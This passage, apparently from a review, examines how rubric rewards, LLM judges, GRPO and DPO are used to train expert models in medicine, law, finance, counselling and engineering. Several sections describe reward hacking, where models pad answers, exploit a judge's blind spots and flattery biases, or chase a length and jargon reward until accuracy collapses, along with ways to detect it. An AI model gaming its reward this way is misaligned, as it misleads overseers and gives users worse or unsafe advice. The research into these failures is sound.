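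Even when GRPO works, it may mostly make a model more consistent. In Shao and colleagues' tests, it made the model's most common answer across many attempts more likely to be correct, but did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was correct. Consistency is valuable in a clinic, where a patient sees one answer. The results also suggest that when a model never reaches a diagnosis, the problem has to be addressed through earlier training or by looking up sources.

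The advantage of fresh answers is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Shao and colleagues compared two versions of a simpler method, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. Using answers from the current model worked much better than using answers from the original SFT model, but only later in training, once the two models had diverged. Shao and colleagues didn't run this comparison with DPO. A DPO developer can also get part of the same benefit by pausing to collect new pairs from the partly trained model.

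## Turning professional standards into rewards

GRPO can train a model on questions that have no single correct answer if an LLM judge grades the responses against a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the general method and treats a verifiable reward as a special case, a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer matches the known correct one. That year, the Chinese company Baichuan trained Baichuan-M2, a 32-billion-parameter medical model, with rubrics generated for consultations with simulated patients.

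### From a rubric to a number

Suppose the patient on warfarin asks again about a sore knee, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Suggests paracetamol and gives the daily limit | +8 |
| Explains exercises that may help | +6 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | +6 |
| Suggests ibuprofen or a similar drug | −8 |

The reward is usually the total points for the criteria the judge marks as met, divided by the maximum of 20. Negative rewards are set to 0. The last column of the next table gives each answer's GRPO advantage in a group of four.

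| Answer | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: paracetamol and its limit, exercises, when to see a doctor | 20 | 1.0 | +1.39 |
| B: the same, plus ibuprofen on bad days | 12 | 0.6 | +0.28 |
| C: paracetamol and its limit, nothing more | 8 | 0.4 | −0.28 |
| D: ibuprofen, nothing more | −8 | 0 | −1.39 |

Answer B could cause a serious bleed, but its reward is above the group's mean of 0.5, so training makes it more probable. Training makes C, which is brief and safe, less probable. Putting C above B would require a penalty of more than 12, and the largest that HealthBench allows is 10.

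The cut-off at 0 also gives D the same score as a blank page, so training couldn't favour one over the other. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a formula that gives credit for each bad behaviour the answer avoids and divides by all 28 points. A blank page then scores 0.29 and D scores 0, but B still beats C, by 0.71 to 0.57.

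Partial credit produces fewer groups with equal scores than a right-or-wrong reward would, and *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends keeping partial credit for GRPO.

### A penalty that outweighs any gain

*ProMedical* keeps three scores separate. Proficiency, $S_1$, is the weighted share of the essential criteria that an answer meets, from 0 to 1. Excellence, $S_2$, counts extra qualities such as empathy. Safety, $S_3$, counts violations such as dangerous advice. The reward is

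$$r = \mathrm{clip}(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\ 0,\ 1+\beta) - \lambda S_3, \qquad \lambda \ge 1+\beta$$

where $\alpha$ sets the value of each bonus and $\beta$ is the room for bonuses above a perfect proficiency score. Since $\lambda$ is at least as large as the highest possible score for the rest of the answer, no answer with a violation can score above zero.

With $\beta = 0.2$, $\lambda = 1.2$ and no bonuses, answer B scores 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, while C stays at 0.4. B's advantage becomes −0.25 and C's becomes +0.49, so training now favours the safe answer. But if all four answers suggested ibuprofen, the penalty would lower every score equally and leave the advantages unchanged.

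Gemini 3 Pro drafted training rubrics for about 52,000 medical instructions, and medical professionals corrected only a sample of them. They corrected a batch of 500 in each round, and the corrected rubrics became examples in Gemini's prompt for the next round. By the end, 96.4% of Gemini's rubrics passed their review. GPT-4.1 then judged which criteria the answers met, and matched the experts 93.2% of the time. For the 795-case test set, however, licensed physicians labeled every answer, with a weighted kappa of 0.88.

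The team used these data to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model that compares two answers on one criterion at a time. That model supplied the scores for GRPO on 10,000 other instructions.

The abstract states that GRPO improved Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy by 22.3% and its safety compliance by 21.7%. These figures match a different comparison in the results, between the reward model and the untrained Qwen3-8B as judges of other models' answers. The reward model ranked 86.6% of pairs correctly overall, compared with 64.3% for Qwen3-8B, and 87.4% against 65.6% on safety. The figures are therefore evidence that the reward model is a better judge, but they don't show how much safer the trained model's own answers became. The only evidence on those answers is a chart in which the trained model beats versions trained with two other kinds of reward.

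The reward model also beat GPT-5, which ranked 76.4% of pairs correctly, but the reward model had the advantage of training on rubrics from the same process that produced the test. It still missed 13% of safety violations, and each dangerous answer it misses keeps its full reward.

### Rubrics based on what the care team did next

*CLR-voyance* bases its rubrics on hospital records. The researchers took admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, and cut each one at a random point. The model in training receives only the events before the cut. Another model, Qwen3-32B, receives the whole record and writes a question about the patient, a reference answer supported by later events, and a rubric. The rubric must not mention those later events, because the model in training doesn't have access to them.

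Suppose a patient becomes short of breath after surgery, and the team orders a CT scan that finds a clot in the lung. A question based on this case might ask what to do when the shortness of breath begins, and the rubric might give 8 points for suggesting the scan.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, adding rewards for correct formatting to the rubric score. In a separate experiment, they used SFT on the reference answers. The table shows the percentage scores on new admissions.

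| Version of Qwen3-8B | Overall | Accuracy | Completeness | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.3 | 66.6 | 58.7 | 91.6 |
| SFT | 52.4 | 42.1 | 17.8 | 86.0 |
| GRPO | 78.0 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 90.2 |
| GRPO, then merging | 84.9 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 90.5 |

SFT did badly partly because each reference answer is short and names a single action, while the rubrics give points for many.

GRPO raised the overall score from 75.28% to 77.95%, about level with GPT-5's 77.83%. Merging the trained model with the original raised it further, to 84.91%. In each row of weights, the merge keeps roughly the largest 15% of the changes GRPO made and resets the other weights to their original values.

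Merging therefore accounts for 72% of the total improvement, although it involves no further training on rubrics or patients. The researchers think it removes noise that GRPO introduced while keeping the useful changes. Four versions of the procedure scored within 0.7 points of one another, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular setting. However, merging didn't raise the overall score of every model. With MedGemma-4B, GRPO raised the score from 27.0% to 63.4%, and merging left it there. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points, but communication fell by 16.2.

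### Longer answers and a shared grader

The merged model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. Its largest lead was 21.4 points, in completeness, while GPT-5 was slightly ahead on communication. Despite its longer answers, the merged model triggered fewer of the rubrics' negative criteria, which list errors, at 1.30% against 1.79% for GPT-5.

Qwen3-32B wrote the rubrics, scored the training answers and graded the test, all with the same formula. The trained model could therefore learn what this judge tends to accept, while GPT-5 could not. HealthBench is a fairer test because physicians wrote its criteria. The merged model scored 41.5% on it, up from 36.4% for the original Qwen3-8B. That gain is about half as large as the gain on the researchers' own test, but it suggests that some of the improvement carries over.

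As a more independent check, four physicians compared answers without knowing which model wrote them. Two orthopaedic surgeons judged spine cases, and two family doctors judged cases involving obesity. The table shows how often they preferred the merged model.

| Compared with | Spine cases | Obesity cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model | 94.2% | 82.2% |
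| Original Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 62.7% |

The surgeons wanted exhaustive answers, and one comment described missing something as medical negligence. The family doctors wanted the conclusion first and fewer tests. A reward for completeness therefore suits some clinicians much better than others, though two physicians per specialty are too few to tell whether these preferences reflect the specialty's needs or personal taste.

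The physicians also reviewed the rubrics and rated 89% of the criteria relevant. In their comments, they described dangerous errors that remained after training. The model sometimes gave too little weight to old age, proposed new drugs without mentioning those the patient already took, or inferred a heart attack and recommended aggressive treatment. The researchers suggest adding criteria for drug interactions and age.

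### Whether the care given is a sound standard

To include only successful care, the researchers left out admissions followed by death or readmission within two years. But patients can recover despite an unnecessary test or a poor choice of drug. The clinical team's decision may also have depended on local habit or on which scanner was free. If two treatments were equally reasonable, the rubric may give points only for the one the team chose.

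The exclusion also removes many frail and chronically ill patients, whose care often involves the hardest decisions. The training data therefore includes few such patients, and a test built with the same exclusion can't measure how well the model would treat them.

The physicians flagged almost none of the questions as clinically invalid, which is good evidence that the questions made sense at that point in the admission. It is weaker evidence that the team's answer was the best one. A physician could judge this by marking each recorded decision as necessary, acceptable or doubtful before it becomes part of a rubric.

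### Use in a hospital

A public hospital has used the system for more than six months to draft parts of thousands of notes a day. Clinicians can edit each draft before saving it. The developers first tried SFT followed by DPO on the hospital's own notes. Those models learned the drafting style but did poorly on sections that require reasoning, such as the assessment and plan, so the developers turned to rubrics.

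This is a useful practical comparison, although the training data changed along with the method. The amount of use suggests that the system fits the hospital's work, but it doesn't establish that the drafts are accurate or that patients benefit.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the clearest warning about rubric rewards. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical rubrics and had another language model grade its answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

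| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| GRPO, adding up points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| GRPO, same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| GRPO, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GRPO, groups rewritten with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training with a reward that added up points raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in a long text.

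The researchers found the cause of this behaviour by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and rescoring them. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test didn't lower it at all. A model can therefore earn a higher reward by dropping the key advice and naming one more relevant item.

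Grouping makes this harder because a group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the warfarin example, suggesting paracetamol and avoiding ibuprofen could form one group worth 16 points, and the other two criteria could form a second group worth 12. Answer B then scores 12 out of 28, or 0.43, and the short safe answer C scores 16 out of 28, or 0.57.

The paper attributes the collapse to adding up points, but grouping the same criteria recovered only 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Even the best version stayed 17 points below the untrained model. The experiment also used no KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value used in *ProMedical*, the model stayed close to the untrained model on both measures, so the penalty prevented the harm but also most of the benefit.

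In the same study, SFT on example answers from the same collection raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched the best GRPO version on HealthBench, but accuracy on MedQA fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. A developer who has good example answers should check that rubric training beats SFT on criteria the model has never trained on.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that answers also get worse because rubrics contain too few penalties. In the rubrics they studied, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something and 8.6% rewarded avoiding a fault. In HealthBench, the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%. They trained a model on medical questions with an accurate judge, then had three strong models compare its answers with the original model's. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they graded by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they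 graded without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The two explanations complement each other. Adding up points lets a model offset a missed decision with easy extras, and with too few penalties, those extras rarely lower its score. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes the same padding in early medical training runs. Its developers responded by penalising answers that contained little distinct information for their length, and by adding correctness criteria that override the other scores.

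Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the average answer shrank from 683 tokens to 425 with rubrics written by people, and to 364 with the paper's own more general criteria. But the paper acknowledges that a short answer can satisfy a rubric without being good. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, forcing answers to be shorter barely improved their appropriateness.

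### How closely LLM judges match physicians

Several studies compare LLM judges with physicians on the same decisions. Most use macro-F1, which averages the F1 for criteria an answer meets and the F1 for those it doesn't. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites the result for HealthBench's original judge, GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B on 29,511 HealthBench decisions. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, tested judges on 52 of the English cases. *ClinConsensus* (2026) covers 82,500 decisions about answers in Chinese.

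| Study | Judge | Agreement with physicians | Agreement among physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EvidenceAgentBench* | GPT-4.1 | F1 0.709 | Similar |
| *MeditronFO* | Gemma-4-31B | F1 0.698 | F1 0.672 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Several | F1 0.667 to 0.674 | F1 0.728 |
| *ClinConsensus* | GPT-5.1 | F1 0.759 | |
| | Qwen3-8B | F1 0.777 | |
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | Gemini 3 Flash | Kappa 0.694 | Kappa 0.709 |
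| *CLR-voyance* | Qwen3-32B | Kappa 0.42 | |

The better judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. That is a modest standard, since the two physicians who judged each Japanese case agreed on only 75.6% of criteria. A larger model isn't always a better judge, as Qwen3-8B's result shows. Judging medical images was harder for earlier models. In *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that even the best models of the time matched three physicians' choices only moderately well, and some medical models did little better than chance.

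A lenient judge can still show high overall agreement with physicians when answers meet most of the criteria. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, therefore reports agreement separately for the criteria that physicians marked as met and as not met. When the judge's scores are used as a reward, agreement on the unmet criteria matters more, because the model earns points for each fault the judge overlooks.

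Scores also depend on which judge gives them. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites a study in which replacing the judge changed pass rates by 9 to 22 percentage points for three of four models. In the German study, four of five judges rated their own answers 8 to 16 points higher than judges from other model families did. On the hardest questions, the typical physician declined to judge 13.7% of answers, while two of the best LLM judges never declined.

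Clearer wording may not solve these problems. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics made LLM judges agree more with one another, but not with people. Checking that several LLM judges agree is therefore no substitute for comparing their judgements with those of physicians.

### What a biased judge does to training

A judge's random mistakes partly cancel out over many answers, but GRPO makes answers that benefit from consistent mistakes more probable. Suppose a judge usually penalizes advice to take ibuprofen but misses it when the answer says "an anti-inflammatory from the pharmacy". Few answers contain that phrase at first, so the judge looks accurate. But the answers that do contain it aren't penalized, so training makes them more common.

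Mahmoud and colleagues measured this effect by training the same 7-billion-parameter model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and the strong judge 4.8%. During training, a panel of three stronger models checked the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. The share of these credits that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

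With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising, but the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score improved until the end. A judge tested only on answers from before training can therefore look much safer than it is.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as when it named paracetamol but not its daily limit. They also credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones should reduce the first kind of mistake, but it also gives the model more small items to earn credit for.

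*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a way to study such failures by giving the judge a known bias. Models have also exploited judges' biases toward flattery and answers that contain self-praise.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. At intervals, the developer has the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compares how probable the model finds those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the model learns what the rubric requires. With the weak judge, they stopped converging partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. A developer can use this to decide when to stop training, but the probabilities can also keep converging when the rubric omits the most dangerous mistake.

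## Applying the methods outside medicine

As in medicine, the choice between DPO and GRPO depends largely on how much of the experts' judgement a program can check. The table shows how this applies to four other fields.

| Field | What experts judge | What a program can check | Method that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | How the law applies to a client's facts, and which risks to mention | Recorded court decisions, and whether a cited case exists | GRPO for predicting decisions, rubrics or DPO for advice |
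| Finance | Whether a plan suits the client | Calculations, and labels such as "positive news" | GRPO for calculations, SFT or DPO for labels, rubrics for advice |
| Mental health care | Whether a reply comforts someone without reinforcing a harmful belief | Very little | DPO on trained raters' comparisons |
| Engineering | Which test to run first, and whether a repair is safe | Exam answers, and whether the repair cured the fault | GRPO where records show the outcome, DPO for the order of steps |

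### Law: rewarding the decision or the reasoning

A program can compare a predicted charge or sentence with the court's, but this check can miss errors in the rest of the answer, such as a wrong statute cited for the right charge. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to reward the whole answer. With help from legal experts, they defined three qualities to score: legal style, the elements an answer needs (parties, facts, statutes and decision), and the chain of reasoning. Formulas scored style by comparing answers with 1,000 Chinese court judgments. A language model scored the elements, and either fixed rules or the language model scored the reasoning.

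They used these scores to make preference pairs from five models' answers, then trained a reward model for each quality. The experts helped set the criteria, but no lawyer chose between two answers. The table shows how Qwen3-8B performed after each kind of training. For GRPO with an outcome reward, the style reward was based on overlap with a reference text.

| Training | Style (out of 10) | Elements (%) | Reasoning (%) |
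|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| SFT | 7.32 | 60.6 | 56.0 |
| DPO | 5.21 | 58.1 | 54.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO with an outcome reward | 8.43 | 60.9 | 55.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO with the reward model | 8.54 | 66.7 | 56.4 |

GRPO with the reward model did best on all three, though its lead over SFT in reasoning was only 0.4 points. DPO did worse than SFT, but Cai and colleagues seem to have applied it to the original model, so the result doesn't show what DPO would add after SFT.

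The reasoning test also scores how well the model identifies the legal basis of a decision. That score fell from 42.1 to 39.4 after SFT, and to 37.9 after GRPO with the outcome reward. This supports Cai and colleagues' argument that an outcome reward does not account for how the model reached its answer. But their own reward model raised the score only to 39.6, still below where it was before SFT.

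*LegalEvolver* (2026) gives further evidence for GRPO after SFT. Its model searches legal sources before predicting a judgment, and a language model scores each search query against a rubric. Without GRPO, five reported scores fell by 1.5 to 4.3 points. On one of them, using GRPO without the targeted rubrics scored slightly lower than omitting GRPO (52.8 against 53.0).

Other legal projects also get their preferences from models. *LegalDrill* (2026) uses a teacher model's choices to supply the answers for SFT and the pairs for DPO. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) builds pairs that differ in one detail of a regulation, a method much like inserting errors into X-ray reports.

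*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a way to check more of the law automatically. A model would be trained with GRPO to translate legal rules into formal code, with rewards for translations that pass tests taken from legal commentary and worked examples. This could work well for a tax threshold, but much less well for a rule that depends on what is "reasonable".

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

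In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately trained a model on a bad reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to produce more citations, more legal jargon and longer answers, then tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions. Even with a KL penalty, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the model gave an answer in the required form only 10.9% of the time, down from 90.0% before training.

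Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, but a simpler possible explanation, based on their training logs, is that the model often ran out of room for its answer. It could write at most 256 tokens and was told to put its answer last. The reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, more than 256 tokens can hold, and the text grew to fill the limit. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations without testing the model under a higher limit.

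When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training. The 66% figure comes from about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability.

The researchers extracted case names from a sample of the trained model's answers, and every name had a plausible form. Checking the format therefore can't catch an invented case, so a developer needs to look up each one in a database. Even a real case may not support the point the model cites it for, so a lawyer needs to judge whether it does.

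### Rubrics written by professionals

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart to HealthBench in law and finance. For this benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 500 legal and 600 financial questions with 19,356 criteria. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance professionals had a master's degree, a professional charter or at least six years' experience. The benchmark uses HealthBench's point scale, and one criterion deducts points for discussing a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question.

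Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. Two experts agreed less on whether answers met the criteria, with a kappa of 0.59. As in medicine, a good LLM judge agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other, with GPT-4.1 reaching a kappa of 0.61.

PRBench is a test, but developers have started to train models for it. In *Autodata* (2026), language models write legal questions and rubrics for GRPO, and another model reviews them. The reviewer is instructed to guard against questions on which every answer scores the same, and against criteria that require one named case when a similar one would be acceptable. These checks are sensible, but the training rubrics contain only the models' own knowledge of legal work.

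*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested which models judge legal answers best. Legal annotators wrote rubrics from reference answers, and rules or a language model scored the candidate answers. Annotators then checked each preference, leaving 1,331 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7, a general model, picked the preferred answer 86.9% of the time. The best specially trained reward model did so 78.3% of the time, and LegalOne-8B, a legal model, 74.7%.

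Showing Claude the reference answer raised its accuracy to 91.8%. The reference helped most on tasks with a fairly fixed answer, such as predicting a sentence. On document drafting, it raised Claude's accuracy by 2.8 points but lowered another model's by 5.2. Real cases are probably harder than these results suggest, because Huang and colleagues dropped every pair where the annotator disagreed with the automatic score.

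Using a different LLM judge may change few of the training labels. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* repeated its labelling with other LLM judges, and 91.7% of pairs kept the same preferred answer while 1.2% reversed. This agreement does not rule out mistakes that all the judges share.

### Finance: labels, calculations and advice

In *FinDPO*, Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to label financial news and tweets as positive, negative or neutral. In each preference pair, the correct label was the preferred answer. The rejected answer was the model's own label if that was wrong, and a random wrong label otherwise. Nobody compared two answers, although the researchers call this human preference alignment. The table shows F1 on held-out examples.

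| Data | Examples | Source of labels | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 4,840 | 16 people with finance or business backgrounds | 0.829 | 0.865 |
| Tweets | 11,930 | Existing annotations | 0.850 | 0.872 |
| News articles | 16,200 | A GPT model | 0.708 | 0.833 |

The reported average rose from 0.771 with SFT to 0.846 with DPO. The gain was by far the largest on articles labelled by a GPT model, so much of the improvement may come from reproducing that model's labels. DPO also replaced SFT here instead of following it. Even so, the results suggest that SFT is not always enough for short labels, although it was in Savage's classification task.

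After DPO, the model assigned a probability of 1.0 to whichever label it chose, so Iacovides and colleagues had to rescale these probabilities before ranking companies by how favourable their news was. They then simulated buying shares in the top 35% of companies and betting against the bottom 35%. The simulated return was 67% a year after trading costs.

The simulation is weak evidence for DPO because it didn't include the SFT version. The model may also have already learned how some of the companies fared, since Llama 3 came out in 2024 and the simulation covered 2015 to 2021.

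**Checkable reasoning.** *Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer comparison of training methods. DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning and answers for financial questions, another language model filtered them, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the remaining examples. They then trained the model with GRPO on questions that had definite answers, rewarding the right format and a correct answer. Financial experts checked a set of exam questions, but the reward did not include expert preferences.

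| Training | FinQA (calculations from financial data) | Ant_Finance | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 85.0 | 65.6 |
| GRPO only | 62.1 | 72.2 | 67.8 |
| SFT only | 73.0 | 76.0 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 76.0 | 81.0 | 75.2 |

GRPO added 3.3 points after SFT. Without SFT first, the GRPO-trained model often produced incoherent text, including an answer about share prices with the words "apple banana" in the middle. Some of the 3.3-point gain may come from extra data, because GRPO used hard questions that the filter had removed from the SFT set. Although the average score rose, the finished model scored 4 points below the original on Ant_Finance.

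One of Liu's examples shows why correct calculations aren't enough in financial advice. A client with 500,000 yuan asks whether to choose a three-year deposit at 3.5% or a government bond at 4%. The deposit would grow to about 554,359 yuan and the bond to 560,000, so the reference answer is to choose the bond. An adviser would also ask whether the client might need the money within three years, but a reward for matching the reference answer gives no credit for asking this.

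*RealFin* (2026) tests models, including Fin-R1, on questions that omit such details. It credits Fin-R1's training with better numerical reasoning, a separate skill from noticing what the client hasn't mentioned. *FinWorld* (2025) adds a second stage of GRPO in real or simulated markets. Profit is easy to measure there, but a profitable strategy can be too risky for a particular client. For advice, rubrics like PRBench's are a better starting point because they include criteria for handling uncertainty and disclosing risk.

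### Mental health care: principles applied by a model

*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) describes *PsyCoPref*, a set of preference pairs for counselling. The team worked with experts in social work and psychiatry to write seven principles for a good reply, such as showing empathy, avoiding harm and encouraging clients to explore their own feelings. Four language models replied to each of 26,483 client messages, and GPT-4o scored every reply on each principle. Two replies to the same message became a preference pair if their average scores, out of 5, differed by at least 1 point.

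The preferences came from GPT-4o, which followed professional principles. Two psychotherapists checked 200 pairs. One agreed with GPT-4o's choices on 92% of them and the other on 85%, and the two agreed with each other on 87%.

Averaging the seven scores can hide serious harm, just as adding up rubric points can. A reply that scores 1 for avoiding harm and 5 on everything else averages 4.4, so it would beat a reply that scores 3 on all seven. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

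Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs with DPO. They also trained a version in rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight new replies to each message, and a reward model picked the best and worst for the next DPO update. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each version's replies to its own.

| Version | No length limit | Similar length to GPT-4o's replies |
|---|---|---|
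| Original | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| DPO in rounds | 87.0% | 77.0% |

When replies were kept to a similar length, the model trained on fixed pairs only equalled GPT-4o, so much of its apparent lead came from writing longer replies. The model trained in rounds still outperformed GPT-4o under this constraint. The therapists also preferred this model's replies, and their verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's in 82.5% of cases. This makes the improvement more believable, but two therapists judging single replies can't show whether clients would benefit from a course of counselling.

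The paper's main example also shows that comparing two replies can miss an omission they share. A client describes a fear of being killed by family members and suspects that the problem is more than anxiety. The trained model's reply is warmer and more detailed than GPT-4o's, but neither recommends a psychiatric assessment. Zhang and colleagues intend the model to draft replies for therapists, who could add that recommendation, and they advise against showing its replies to clients without review.

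### What users miss in emotional support

Collecting preferences from users would be cheaper than hiring therapists. *What Users Cannot See* tests whether users notice the same things as trained raters. The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts in three ways: with no assigned role, as a friend and as a therapist. They then measured how much each reply soothed the poster, reframed the situation or endorsed the poster's view of it.

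Suppose someone writes that a friend hasn't called back because she despises them. A model can soothe ("That must hurt"), reframe ("She may just be busy") or endorse the belief ("She clearly doesn't respect you"). Assigning GPT-5.6 the role of a friend or a therapist made it more soothing. The friend role also raised endorsement by 0.21 standard deviations and slightly reduced reframing, while the therapist role lowered endorsement by 0.10 standard deviations and raised reframing by 0.22.

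The researchers then asked 94 American adults to rate 90 of the replies. The adults found the friend's and therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. When both trained raters had identified a form of endorsement, most lay raters noticed it in only 18 of 30 instances, or 60%. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%.

Even the trained raters often disagreed about endorsement, and endorsement isn't always a fault. Someone whose employer has cheated them may need to hear that it was wrong. The lay raters were reading strangers' posts, and the study didn't follow what happened to anyone afterwards. But the results suggest that training with DPO on users' preferences would do little to reduce harmful endorsement. Two LLM judges matched the trained raters' average scores fairly well (kappa 0.63 to 0.72), so they could screen far more replies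 for it than the raters could read.

Patients' priorities still matter for other qualities. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), 62.7% of 335 patient personas ranked empathy first. But each of the five criteria had an average importance rating between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5, so a model trained for empathy alone would neglect qualities that the personas valued almost as much.

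### Engineering without specialist preferences

Kumar, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to diagnose faults in cars. They continued its pretraining on automotive text, then applied SFT with a mixture of automotive and general instructions. They had no automotive preference data for the DPO stage, so they used UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset of judgements by GPT-4. They tested the model on 876 multiple-choice questions from practice material for mechanics' certification exams.

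| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General SFT only | 30.7% |
| Automotive pretraining, then general SFT | 37.8% |
| SFT including automotive tasks | 38.2% |
| Automotive pretraining, then SFT including automotive tasks | 44.4% |
| The same, then DPO on general preferences | 45.3% |

Training on the automotive data added almost 14 points, while DPO added 0.9, or eight more correct answers. A difference that small could easily be chance, though Kumar and colleagues take it as evidence for preference training. DPO also took 144 hours of processor time, about three times as long as SFT. A general model of 8 billion parameters without this training scored 46.9%, slightly more than the final automotive model.

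One would expect a small gain, because general preferences contain little about engines and an exam mostly tests knowledge. Mechanics' comparisons could teach other skills, such as checking a cheap fuse before removing an expensive part. Kumar and colleagues plan to collect automotive preferences and repeat the DPO stage. Repair records could also supply a reward for GRPO if they show whether the fault came back, although this would also reward fixing the fault by replacing parts unnecessarily.

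### Which findings carry over

| Finding from medicine | Evidence in other fields |
|---|---|
| GRPO can improve a model after SFT | Tested in finance and law, though a reward for the outcome alone added little in *LexReward* |
| DPO can improve a model after SFT | One very small gain in engineering, using general preferences |
| LLM judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another | Tested in law, finance and emotional support |
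| Users and experts judge answers differently | Tested in emotional support |
| A reward for form can make answers worse | Tested in law |
| Experts' corrections to labels or rubrics improve the trained model | Assumed |
| A penalty for serious harm should outweigh all other points | Assumed |

The largest gap is that the training studies from these four fields took their preferences from models, rules or existing labels, not from practitioners. A law firm that pays lawyers to compare answers would therefore be relying on evidence from medicine, where physicians' edits to rubrics helped on some tests and not on others. The firm could test whether its lawyers' judgements help by training one model on an LLM judge's labels and another on the same pairs with the labels corrected by lawyers. Other lawyers could then compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

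## Testing the trained model with experts

A high reward at the end of training may mean that the model's answers improved or that the scorer misses some of their flaws. Testing on new cases with the same scorer doesn't show which, but people who had no part in the scoring can notice those flaws. For *TrustMed-RL* (2026), two senior physicians reviewed 200 diagnostic cases that an automatic check had accepted. They graded how well the model interpreted findings, used evidence and grounded its conclusions. Only 67% of the cases scored at least 4 out of 5 on all three.

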